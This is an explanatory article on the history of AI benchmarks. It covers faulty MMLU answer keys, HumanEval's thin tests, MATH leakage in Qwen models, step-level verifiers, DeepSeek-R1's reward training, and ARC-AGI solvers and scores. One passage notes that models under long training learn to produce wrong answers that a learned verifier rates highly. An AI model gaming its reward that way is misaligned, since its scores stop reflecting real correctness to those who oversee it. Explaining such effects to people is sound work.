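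### MMLU's keys

Truong and colleagues checked a mix of five MMLU subjects (college chemistry, econometrics, computer security, abstract algebra and US foreign policy) and found that at least 5.5% of the questions were faulty. The answer key for one econometrics question defines a parsimonious model as one that "includes too many variables", which is the opposite of the truth. For a computer security question about which of four properties is not one of the three classic goals of security, the key lists availability, which is one of them.

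Careless copying caused other faults. An econometrics question refers to "question 21" without including it. In a chemistry question, a note from the original book became option A and moved the real answers down by one, so the key points to a wrong answer. High-school mathematics had far fewer faults, with two among the 50 most suspicious questions. A few points' difference between a model's scores in two subjects may therefore come partly from the quality of the questions.

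These flaws mattered little in 2020, when the best model scored 48.9%, but they matter a great deal for a model like o3, which OpenAI scored at 93.3%. At least 3.3% of the questions in the table's eight subjects were faulty, and the experts read only 200 of the 1,349. If the rest of MMLU is similar, faulty questions could account for half or more of o3's errors. Gema and colleagues had earlier analysed MMLU's errors and produced a re-annotated version, MMLU-Redux, which is a better basis for comparing models at this level.

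### HumanEval's missing tests

HumanEval's main fault raises scores, because its few tests per problem let some wrong programs pass.

A program that gives the wrong output for one input in a hundred will pass eight randomly chosen tests, about as many as a HumanEval problem has, 92% of the time. It would pass 764 random tests, roughly the number per problem in the EvalPlus project's HumanEval+, less than once in 2,000 tries. Adding tests is easy once a correct reference solution exists, because a computer can run that solution on any new input to find the right output.

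The choice of test inputs matters as well as their number. The Codex programs that treated 1 as a prime number were wrong only on that input, so thousands of tests with large numbers would not have caught them. The people who wrote HumanEval's tests by hand could pick such cases, so eight of their tests probably catch more errors than eight random ones.

If HumanEval+ keeps the original tests, a given set of programs can't score higher on it than on HumanEval. The ranking can still change, since a model whose programs often fail on unusual inputs will lose more than one whose programs handle them. A few programs with undetected bugs would be enough to erase Claude 3.5 Sonnet's three-problem lead over GPT-4o.

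### How much of the rise was ability

GSM8K provides the clearest evidence of real improvement. Leakage explains almost none of the rise from PaLM's 56.9% to around 95% for the leading models, which did about as well on GSM1k. It seems fair to subtract several points from the Phi and Mistral families' scores. The leading models became reliable at solving short, clearly worded arithmetic problems, and the effect of adding irrelevant facts in GSM-Symbolic shows that the clear wording mattered.

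Leakage is harder to define on MMLU. A model that has read a question about chromosomes with its answer has learned a fact about chromosomes, which is what the test is supposed to measure, unless it remembers only the letter of the correct choice. The questions came from free websites, so some copies were probably in the training data from the start. But scores rose steadily with model size and the amount of training text, so most of the improvement from 44% to about 90% seems to reflect greater knowledge, although differences of a point or two at the top don't mean much.

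HumanEval's scores are the most inflated, because leakage and missing tests both raise them. OpenAI wrote the problems by hand, but that prevented leakage only until it published them. The models of 2024 were certainly far better than Codex at writing short functions, but a score of 92% doesn't mean that 92% of a model's programs were correct, because the tests miss some errors.

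## 2024 and 2025: reasoning models and the MATH ceiling

Models took longer to reach high scores on MATH than on MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.7% on GSM8K, according to the *ChatGLM* report, but only 64.3% on MATH, according to *simple-evals*. Gemini Ultra scored 53.2% on MATH in December 2023, and Claude 3 Opus scored 60.1% in March 2024. By January 2025 the best scores were around 97%, on a sample of the same test.

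Majority voting, which had helped Minerva in 2022, could not have closed that gap. It solves a problem only if the right answer comes up more often than any wrong one. One MATH problem is to simplify $\tan 100^\circ + 4\sin 100^\circ$, which takes several trigonometric identities in an order that is hard to guess. A version of GPT-4 found the answer, $-\sqrt{3}$, in 0.1% of its attempts, or about two in 1,860, and more attempts would not make it the most common answer. Frequency is also a poor guide in less extreme cases. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test where a small model answered each problem 64 times. Its most frequent answers were generally right and its rarest mostly wrong, but those in between could be either.

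### A verifier that scores every step

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, looked for a better way to pick out the rare correct solutions. Like Cobbe and colleagues on GSM8K, they used a verifier, but theirs judged each step instead of the whole solution:

1. A version of GPT-4 with extra training on mathematical text writes solutions, one step per line.
2. People mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stop at the first wrong one. "Neutral" covers steps that are valid but unhelpful or slightly misleading.
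3. The verifier trains on these labels until it can estimate the probability that a step is correct.
4. For each test problem, GPT-4 writes 1,860 solutions. The verifier's score for a solution is the product of its step probabilities, and the solution with the highest score counts as the answer.

One of the problems concerns a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, $x$. Here are two solutions with made-up probabilities:

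| Step | Solution A | Probability | Solution B | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The denominator is 3x − 7 | 0.99 | The denominator is 3x − 7 | 0.99 |
| 2 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.98 | x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.97 | 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.05 |
| 4 | x = 14 | 0.98 | x = 7 | 0.98 |
| Product | | 0.92 | | 0.05 |

Solution B does not double the 7. Its last step follows correctly from the one before, but a single wrong step is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

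The final data set, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current verifier, because each contained a mistake the verifier had missed. In a smaller experiment, labelling solutions selected this way was about 2.6 times as efficient as labelling solutions chosen at random.

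### Labels for steps or for answers

Lightman and colleagues report that the step-level verifier solved 78.2% of the 500 test problems, compared with 72.4% for a verifier trained only on final answers and 69.6% for majority voting. The gap between the two verifiers is 29 problems, slightly more than sampling noise would normally produce. The answer-only verifier's lead over majority voting is small enough to be noise.

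The two verifiers had trained on different solutions, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The answer-only verifier had about ten times as many solutions, but nobody had selected them for being misleading. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained small verifiers on identical solutions and varied only the labels. Human labels would have cost too much, so the large step-level verifier supplied them. The verifiers trained on step labels did better at every data set size.

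Labels for whole solutions also worked better when they came from the large verifier than from the answer key. The answer key counts a solution as correct even if it reaches the right number through bad reasoning, and the large verifier can catch some of these cases. Step labels therefore seem to help both by exposing lucky answers and by showing where a solution went wrong. An answer-only verifier has to infer where the error is, which is hard when most solutions to a difficult problem contain one.

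An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues found little difference between the two kinds of label on GSM8K. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to the study's smaller number of step labels. The easier test may also have mattered, since a GSM8K solution has only a few steps where a mistake could go unnoticed.

The step-level verifier could still accept a wrong step. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob then moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, Bob's bag has two balls of the colour she moved, and returning either one makes the bags match. GPT-4 counted only one of the two for each colour and answered 1/6 instead of 1/3, and the verifier accepted the step.

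Later researchers found a cheaper way to label steps. According to *MM-PRM* (2025), they had a model finish a solution many times from a given step and counted how often it reached the right answer. A step that usually leads to the right answer is probably sound.

### Where MATH-500 came from

Lightman and colleagues were collecting many labels per problem and worried that the verifier would overfit to MATH's 7,500 training problems. They moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training set and tested only on the remaining 500, which became MATH-500. They had chosen these 500 at random, and the mix of subjects and difficulty levels is close to that of the full test.

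A model that trains on PRM800K has therefore seen 90% of the original test, so only its MATH-500 score is a useful measure. This may also explain why Steinhardt recorded 69.6% as the best MATH score for June 2023, a month after Lightman and colleagues published 78.2%. Their result for majority voting, which didn't use the step labels, was 69.6%.

### Rewarding right answers

Reasoning models came from changing the model that writes the solutions, whereas a verifier only chooses among them. OpenAI presented the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) says the company used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, but gives hardly any details. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

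DeepSeek began with a pretrained model that had 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for any one token. The first version, R1-Zero, learned without any example solutions:

1. The model writes 16 different solutions to a question whose final answer is known.
2. A program gives each solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. (A second reward is for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.)
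3. The program compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that solutions with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 rounds, with 32 questions in each. The comparison in the third step gives each solution an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

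Here $r_i$ is the reward for solution $i$, $G$ is the number of solutions, and "std" is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. Take the MATH problem of finding the smallest value of $\frac{a^2+b^2}{a-b}$ when $a > b > 0$ and $ab = 8$. Four made-up solutions might go like this:

| Working | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites the expression as d + 16/d, with d = a − b, and finds the minimum at d = 4 | 8 | 1 | +1.73 |
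| Does the same, but gives d instead of the minimum | 4 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Tries only a = 4 and b = 2 | 10 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Replaces a² + b² with (a − b)², which leaves a − b | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct solution has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73. If three of the four had been right, each would have had an advantage of only 0.58, so a correct solution counts for more when it is rare. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so the method needs problems that the model can solve sometimes. With 16 attempts per question, a model that succeeds 1% of the time will produce at least one correct solution in about 15% of groups.

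The update then increases this quantity:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

$\rho_i$ is the new probability of solution $i$ divided by its old probability. Making a good solution more likely raises the sum, but only until $\rho_i$ reaches $1+\varepsilon$. This limit, called clipping, stops a few lucky solutions from changing the model too much at once. A further term, left out here, penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself.

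DeepSeek chose not to use a learned verifier to reward steps or whole solutions, because during long training a model tends to find wrong answers that the verifier rates highly. Cobbe and colleagues had seen a mild form of this when they used their verifier to choose among more than 400 solutions. A program that compares the final answer with a key is much harder to exploit, although it also rewards lucky guesses.

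During training, R1-Zero's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model began to check its results, go back and try other approaches, often after writing "wait". DeepSeek had not shown it how to do any of this. A model that is 95% accurate per step and never corrects itself completes a 20-step solution without a mistake 36% of the time. If it finds and repairs four out of five of its mistakes, its effective accuracy per step rises to 99% and its chance of success to 82%.

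R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the final model, R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples and further training. The first-person style of R1's reasoning comes largely from those examples, and DeepSeek warns against taking it as a sign of human-like intelligence.

### From 64% to 98%

| Model | Date | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | MATH | 64.3% |
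| GPT-4o | May 2024 | MATH | 76.6% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | MATH-500 | 85.5% |
| o1 | September 2024 | MATH-500 | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | MATH-500 | 95.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | MATH-500 | 97.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | MATH-500 | 87.1% |
| o3, highest effort | 2025 | MATH-500 | 98.1% |
| o4-mini, highest effort | 2025 | MATH-500 | 98.2% |

DeepSeek reported the scores for its own models, and OpenAI reported the rest. OpenAI's announcement of o1 calls the test "MATH", but its score for o1-preview matches the one listed for MATH-500 in *simple-evals*. A later run of o1 in *simple-evals* scored 96.4%.

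The gain from GPT-4o to o1 is 34.5 points using the announcement's GPT-4o score of 60.3%, but 18 points using 76.6%. The score on a random sample of 500 problems would normally be within four points of the full-test score, so most of the difference between the two GPT-4o scores must come from something else, such as the prompt or the model version.

Even so, training on right answers made a large difference. GPT-4.5, which came after o1 but didn't have this kind of training, scored about eight points lower. R1-Zero reached 95.9% with no human-written solutions in its reinforcement learning. DeepSeek attributes much of this result to pretraining on a large amount of mathematics and code, which meant the model could already produce some good solutions for the training to reinforce.

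OpenAI wrote in September 2024 that MATH was no longer effective at distinguishing frontier models. This was slightly early, since the same announcement reported scores of 60.3%, 85.5% and 94.8% for OpenAI's own three models, but it was true of the best reasoning models by January 2025. MATH-500 has 500 problems, so even the 1.8-point gap between o1's later score and o4-mini's could be noise. An early version of R1 and the final one differed by 20.8 points on the 2024 AIME (59.0% and 79.8%), the invitational exam that supplied some of MATH's hardest problems, but by only 3.1 points on MATH-500 (94.2% and 97.3%).

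The models with the highest scores in *simple-evals* are o3 and o4-mini. A score of 98.2% means nine wrong answers out of 500, so faulty answer keys can't have kept models far below 100%.

### Problems completed from their openings

MATH had been on the web since 2021, and people discuss its problems on several sites. Hugging Face disabled its copy after a copyright complaint from Art of Problem Solving in January 2025, but many developers had already trained models on web text.

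Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found direct evidence of leakage in Qwen2.5, a family of downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They gave the models only the beginning of a MATH-500 problem. Given "For how many positive integers $n > 1$ is", one model completed the question exactly, with "$2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power?", and correctly answered 7.

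| Given the first 60% of each problem | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: completes the text exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: gives the right answer | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025: completes the text exactly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025: gives the right answer | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Mathematical skill would not enable a model to fill in the missing 40% of a question word for word, so Qwen2.5-Math must have been trained on many of these problems.

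Researchers had become suspicious because Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 even when Shao and colleagues trained it with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. Its score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026). Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse with the same training. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with coin-toss rewards and saw the same contrast between Qwen and Llama. They concluded that the training had helped Qwen retrieve answers it had memorised.

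To test this, they generated long arithmetic expressions that no model could have seen. On these, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. They also found that the standard chat format had lowered the untrained model's score on MATH-500, and that training mostly brought it back to what the model scored without that format, so part of the gain was not learning.

The leakage is well established, but its role in the random-reward result is less certain. Random arithmetic is a different task from MATH, so training could have no effect there for reasons unrelated to leakage. *Checking the Checkers* lists two rival explanations. One is that clipping favours what a model already tends to do, which for Qwen includes reasoning in code. The other is that strong models can benefit from random rewards whether or not they are Qwen models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports the idea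 that random rewards can bring out existing ability. In its experiments, the effect of training on meaningless strings of tokens differed greatly depending on whether a mathematical instruction came with them, for Qwen, Llama and OLMo models alike. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training problems were new to Qwen2.5-Math, but the test problems could still have leaked.

### New competitions

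The Qwen results cast doubt on that family's MATH-500 scores and on studies that used those scores to show that a training method works. They don't show that the leading models relied on memory. New problems test that better, and *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) ran models on competitions as they took place. It found strong signs of leakage in the 2024 AIME, so the scores of o1 and R1 on that exam may be too high.

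GPT-5 averaged 95.0% on the 2025 AIME over four attempts at each problem, while the top 1% of human participants scored 84.4%. On HMMT, a harder student tournament, GPT-5 scored 88.3% and the top 1% scored 66.8%. Both competitions took place in February 2025, six months before GPT-5 came out, so some of the problems could have reached its training data, though they had far less time to spread than MATH's. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each AIME problem, it completed 20% of the problems from 2024 and none from 2025.

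A model that can solve 28 or 29 of 30 recent AIME questions, which are as hard as anything in MATH, has little need for memorised answers to do well on the rest of MATH. OpenAI had turned to the AIME in 2024 because MATH was too easy, but the AIME soon became too easy as well. OpenAI reported that o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 exam with tools.

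## ARC-AGI-1 from 2020 to 2024: flat scores, then o3

Between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI's best MMLU score rose from 43.9% to 88.7%, while its score on ARC-AGI-1, Chollet's set of coloured-grid puzzles, rose only from 0% to 5%. For most of that time the best ARC scores came from hand-written programs that used no machine learning. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation.

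### The 2020 winner

The first ARC competition ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. It offered $20,000 in prizes and drew 913 teams, according to *ARC-AGI-3*. Johan Sokrates Wind won by solving about 21% of the 100 private tasks. Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024), in *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, describe how his program works:

1. It has 42 hand-written operations on grids, such as cropping, recolouring or filling in the inside of a shape. Some come in several variants, for example one per colour, which makes 142 in all.
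2. It applies every operation to all the task's input grids at once, including the test input. It then applies every operation to the results, and so on, up to four operations deep.
3. It discards duplicates. Rotating a grid by 180 degrees twice, for instance, only gives back the original. Up to ten million results can remain.
4. If a result matches every demonstration output, the same operations have already produced an answer for the test input.
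5. If nothing matches, the program lays partial results over one another to get as close as it can.
6. It ranks the candidates by simplicity and submits the top three.

A puzzle whose rule is to copy the largest shape would be easy for this program, because one of its operations extracts the object with the most coloured cells. Rules that take more operations are harder to find, because there are about 400 million sequences of four operations and 58 billion of five. Wind also used only operations that take a single grid. If an operation could combine any two of ten million results, the program would have some 50 trillion pairs to try.

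A better description of a puzzle can reduce the number of candidate solutions a program has to try. *Graphs, Constraints, and Search for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Xu, Khalil and Sanner, 2022) describes a program that changes whole objects instead of grids. On 160 tasks about objects, it solved 57 to Wind's 64, but tried about a thousandth as many candidates. Wind's program had a much larger set of operations, which he wrote after studying many more ARC tasks. Much of the insight therefore came from Wind, a problem Chollet had warned about in 2019. Wind seems to have agreed. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) quotes him: "Unfortunately, I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI."

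Combining his program with the runner-up's solved 31% of the private tasks, and that was still the record in April 2023.

### Why bigger language models barely helped

Chollet's explanation is that a language model stores a huge number of small programs learned from text, and a prompt retrieves one of them. More training text adds more programs, which helps on MMLU. Each ARC task has its own rule, so the model has to combine what it knows into a new program, which he thought models before OpenAI's o1 could not do.

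Poor vision was also part of the problem. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found that GPT-4o could not read cell colours from images of grids larger than 12×12. Greenblatt (2024) notes in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* that people would also struggle with ARC if they had to work from lists of numbers without drawing the grids.

### ARC Prize 2024

In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize 2024, a competition with over $1 million in prizes. Vahdati and colleagues report that the reward for passing 85% was $600,000. Entries had 12 hours for the 100 private tasks and ran offline on a single graphics chip, so they could not use models like GPT-4o.

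The record on the private tasks rose from 33% to 55.5% in about five months, still short of the 85% target, according to ARC Prize (2024). The team MindsAI scored the 55.5% but could not win because it did not publish its code, so first prize went to the ARChitects, with 53.5%. On 100 tasks, a two-point gap could easily be noise, but both teams were well ahead of the next entry, at 40%.

A separate leaderboard allowed commercial models and about 1,000 times as much computation. Its best score was similar, 53.6% on the semi-private tasks.

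### Letting a language model write the programs

Greenblatt kept the idea of searching through programs but had GPT-4o write them:

1. GPT-4o sees the puzzle as images and as text. The text lists the connected shapes and, where the grid size stays the same, the cells that change.
2. It reasons about the rule and writes a Python program for it. It does this about 5,000 times per puzzle.
3. Software runs the programs on the demonstrations. GPT-4o sees what the 12 most promising ones got wrong and writes about 3,000 corrected versions.
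4. The programs that reproduce every demonstration vote on the test output, and the three most popular grids become the answers.

This method solved 50% of 100 public evaluation tasks, with a margin of error of about ten points. Without the corrections, it solved 37%. Better prompts and descriptions of the grids had also raised the score from 25% to 30% with the number of programs held at 1,024.

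Each doubling of the number of programs added about three percentage points. At that rate, going from 34% with 2,048 programs to 85% would take 17 more doublings, or about 270 million programs per puzzle. ARC Prize estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million.

Greenblatt used the result to dispute Chollet's claim that language models learn nothing while they answer. Several thousand random Python programs would almost never include the right one, so GPT-4o must have learned something about the rule from the demonstrations. That seems right, though, as Greenblatt says, a model that needs thousands of attempts has not learned very much.

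### Training on the puzzle itself

MindsAI and the ARChitects relied on test-time training, in which the model gets a brief round of fine-tuning on the puzzle it is about to solve. The changes to its weights last only for that puzzle. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, give a detailed recipe:

1. Fine-tune a language model on a large number of artificial puzzles, so that it knows the format.
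2. Take the new puzzle's demonstrations and hide the output of one. The others serve as demonstrations for it. A puzzle with three demonstrations gives three practice puzzles this way.
3. Make more by flipping, rotating and recolouring all the grids of a practice puzzle together, and by reordering the demonstrations. The limit is 250 per puzzle.
4. Train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on these.
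5. Have the model solve flipped and rotated versions of the real puzzle, undo the change on each answer, and submit the two grids that win the vote.

If the demonstrations are pairs $(x_k, y_k)$ of input and output grids, the practice puzzle that hides the $j$th output is

$$d_j = \big(\{(x_k, y_k)\}_{k \neq j},\; x_j,\; y_j\big)$$

The model receives the other pairs and $x_j$ as input and is trained to produce $y_j$. A rotated copy is still a valid puzzle because the same rotation applies to every grid. If shapes fall to the bottom in the original, they all slide to one side in the copy.

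On the 400 public evaluation tasks, this raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 18.3% to 47.1%. The model scoring 18.3% had already been fine-tuned on artificial puzzles, so the extra 29 points came from training on each puzzle and from voting. In tests on a smaller model, leaving out the transformed copies cut the number of solved tasks by 55%. Sharing one adapter between all the puzzles cut it by 24%, probably because their rules interfere with one another.

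Akyürek and colleagues started from another team's fine-tuned model and reached 53.0%. When they added that team's program-writing system, the score rose to about 62%, close to the 60.2% that online workers averaged with two attempts. The combined system scored only 47.5% on the semi-private tasks. Those tasks may be harder. Akyürek and colleagues had also used 80 of the public tasks to choose their settings, and Llama may have seen the public tasks in pretraining.

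The ARChitects' method was similar. According to *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025), they trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 64 steps on the evaluation puzzles, which took about 51 seconds per puzzle. They chose between candidate answers by checking the probability the model assigned to each one across 16 transformed versions of the puzzle, because a right answer should be likely whichever way up the grids are. *Don’t throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), a paper on MindsAI's approach, reports that voting across transformed copies multiplied the private score by 2.6 and that test-time training multiplied it by a further factor of three.

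These systems used deep learning, which Chollet had not expected to do well on ARC. They learned from a handful of examples, but only after extensive training on similar puzzles, which the score doesn't measure.

### o3 in December 2024

OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test o3, its new reasoning model, before release. ARC Prize ran o3 with 6 samples per task and then with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computation. The table compares the results with earlier ones.

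| System | Semi-private tasks | Public evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one attempt | 5% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one attempt | 14% | 21% |
| o1-preview, one attempt | 18% | 21% |
| Greenblatt's GPT-4o programs | 43% | 42% |
| Best 2024 leaderboard entry | 53.6% | 58.5% |
| o3 preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | 82.8% |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | 91.5% |

The extra samples added 11.8 points on the semi-private tasks, or about 1.6 points each time the number of samples doubled. The higher score was above 85%, but it could not win the prize, which required an open and efficient system.

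ARC Prize has repriced these runs twice, using the prices of other OpenAI models, so any cost given for them needs a date. Since December 2025 it has listed the semi-private runs at $26 and $4,560 per task. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* recorded the original total for the six-sample run on the 400 public tasks as $6,677. ARC Prize's table now lists $66,772, which appears to be left over from a higher price it used from March 2025. At the December 2025 rate of $80 per million tokens, the run would cost about $8,900. By comparison, ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task.

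In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called o3's result "a genuine breakthrough" in adapting to new tasks, and argued that GPT-4 could not have matched it with any amount of extra computation. He guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of thought, using another model to pick out promising ones, and that each chain acts as a program written in ordinary language. He did not consider o3 general intelligence, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. Even with 1,024 samples, it missed about 9% of the public tasks, and he thought the ones it missed were straightforward for people.

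Chollet's account of how o3 worked was speculation, and part of it now looks doubtful. He thought such a system depended on chains of thought written by people, but a month later DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without any. Reasoning training alone doesn't explain o3's ARC score. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500, but Akyürek and colleagues list it at 20.5% on the public ARC tasks, level with o1-preview.

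### How much of the jump was new ability?

OpenAI said it had trained this version of o3 on 75% of ARC's public training tasks. This was within the rules, because Chollet had published those tasks for training and they did not include the semi-private ones. But practice on the format can matter a lot, which makes the comparison with GPT-4o harder to interpret, and in December ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without that training. Four months later, the foundation said the model had been trained on 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could include public evaluation tasks. If it did, the 82.8% and 91.5% scores on public tasks would be weak evidence of o3's ability to solve new tasks, but the semi-private scores would still be valid.

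The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview, and it scored lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% on the semi-private tasks at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but easier tasks tended to finish first, which probably raised the score. OpenAI had not trained the released model directly on ARC, gave it less computation, and had tuned it for chat and other products. Any of these differences could explain the drop.

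I would put more weight on the 53% than on the 87.5%.

The score is still about ten times GPT-4o's. It came from a general product that was not trained directly on ARC, although the product's training data probably included the public tasks in some form.

A third objection is that the test itself was close to saturation. By December 2024 a large combination of cheap Kaggle entries could score 81% on the private tasks, which Chollet took as a sign that ARC-AGI-1 was nearing that point. The 81% may count every task that at least one entry solved, as the 49% figure for 2020 did. If so, no single program had achieved it, because a program would also have to choose between the entries' answers. Even so, methods far cheaper than o3 could between them solve most of the tasks.

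### The right grid from the wrong rule

Suppose a puzzle's rule is to copy the largest shape, and the largest shape in each of its grids is also the widest. A solver that copies the widest shape will get full marks, but it will fail on a grid with a column of five cells beside a row of three.

Moskvichev and colleagues built ConceptARC in 2023 to catch this. It covers 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", with ten tasks for each concept and three test inputs per task. In one task about sameness, the solver must keep only the shapes that match. In another, the solver keeps lines that run in the same direction, and in a third, compares the two halves of a grid. A shortcut might work on one task but is unlikely to work on all ten for a concept.

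| Solver | Average over the 16 concepts | Lowest and highest concept |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91% | 83% and 97% |
| Wind's program | 51% | 23% and 77% |
| 2020 runner-up | 28% | 3% and 57% |
| GPT-4, text only | 19% | 3% and 33% |

The tasks were designed to be easier than Chollet's, which is why Wind's program did much better on them than in the competition. It scored lowest on copying and highest on extending a line to a boundary. People's mistakes were often near misses. One person copied an object to the right place but deleted the original, while Wind's program showed no sign of having grasped copying. The human average is somewhat inflated because Moskvichev and colleagues excluded 67 of their 482 participants for failing very simple tasks or giving empty explanations.

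Reasoning models score far higher on ARC than GPT-4 did, so later studies test more than whether the output grid is correct. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) had o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 state the rule in words as well as produce the grid, and people judged whether each rule captured the intended idea. A stated rule may not be the one the model used, but it can reveal an unintended one, like "the widest shape". *PotARCin* (2026) tests each rule in five ways, because producing an output grid is only one way to use it. It also includes 50 new handmade tasks, which models are less likely to have trained on.

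### Scores since o3

Vahdati and colleagues list three scores reached by February 2026: 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 per task, 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 at $1.88, and 96% for Gemini 3 Deep Think at $7.17. GPT-5.2 Pro's cost was about 390 times lower than the $4,500 they give for o3, but they attribute most of that saving to taking fewer samples per task. The Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million parameters and is not a language model, reached 45%, a score that would have set a record in early 2024.

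Claude Fable 5 reached 98.5% in June 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In November, GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 had the same score, as did several models released in between. A score of 98.5% on 100 tasks leaves one or two unsolved, and the identical scores suggest the models may be failing on the same ones. ARC-AGI-1 can still rank weaker models. Among those released in October and November 2026, scores ranged from 22.7% for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL to 84.5% for Inkling 2 Mini and 94.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

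## ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, 2025 to 2026

ARC Prize published ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with the same kind of coloured grids as ARC-AGI-1 but more complicated rules. The version of o3 that OpenAI released that April scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at medium effort and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. In March 2026 ARC Prize added ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. Leading models scored below 1% at first. By November 2026 the best scores were 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3, although the 100% depends on a disputed choice about how models take the test.

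### Several rules at once

Chollet and colleagues began work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021. They wanted puzzles that brute-force search could not solve, and they worried about leakage. The competitions from 2020 to 2024 had all used the same 100 private tasks, and entrants had received an estimated 10,000 scores on them, each of which revealed a little about the tasks.

Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks have a single rule, such as copying the largest shape. ARC-AGI-2 tasks usually combine several. In one, the test taker has to cut out a framed area, resize the coloured objects and put each one into the hole that matches its shape. In another, each object's position depends on where the previous one went, so the test taker has to place all five in order. Some rules are conditional, such as stacking shapes on the left or right depending on the colour of their outlines. Other tasks include a key, such as coloured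 rectangles with one, two or three holes that show which colour to give shapes with the same number of holes. Chollet and colleagues had found that AI systems had particular trouble with symbols whose meaning the puzzle itself defines.

Longer rules make brute-force search much harder. Wind's winning program from 2020 had about 400 million possible sequences of four operations, and would have about $1.7 \times 10^{17}$ sequences of eight.

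| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| o3, medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| The ARChitects' 2024 entry | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| Wind's 2020 program | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.7 | 21.2% | 0.9% |

Chollet and colleagues treat ARC-AGI-2 scores below 5% as noise, so in spring 2025 the test could not rank any of these systems. MATH had the same problem in 2021.

### Two solvers for every task

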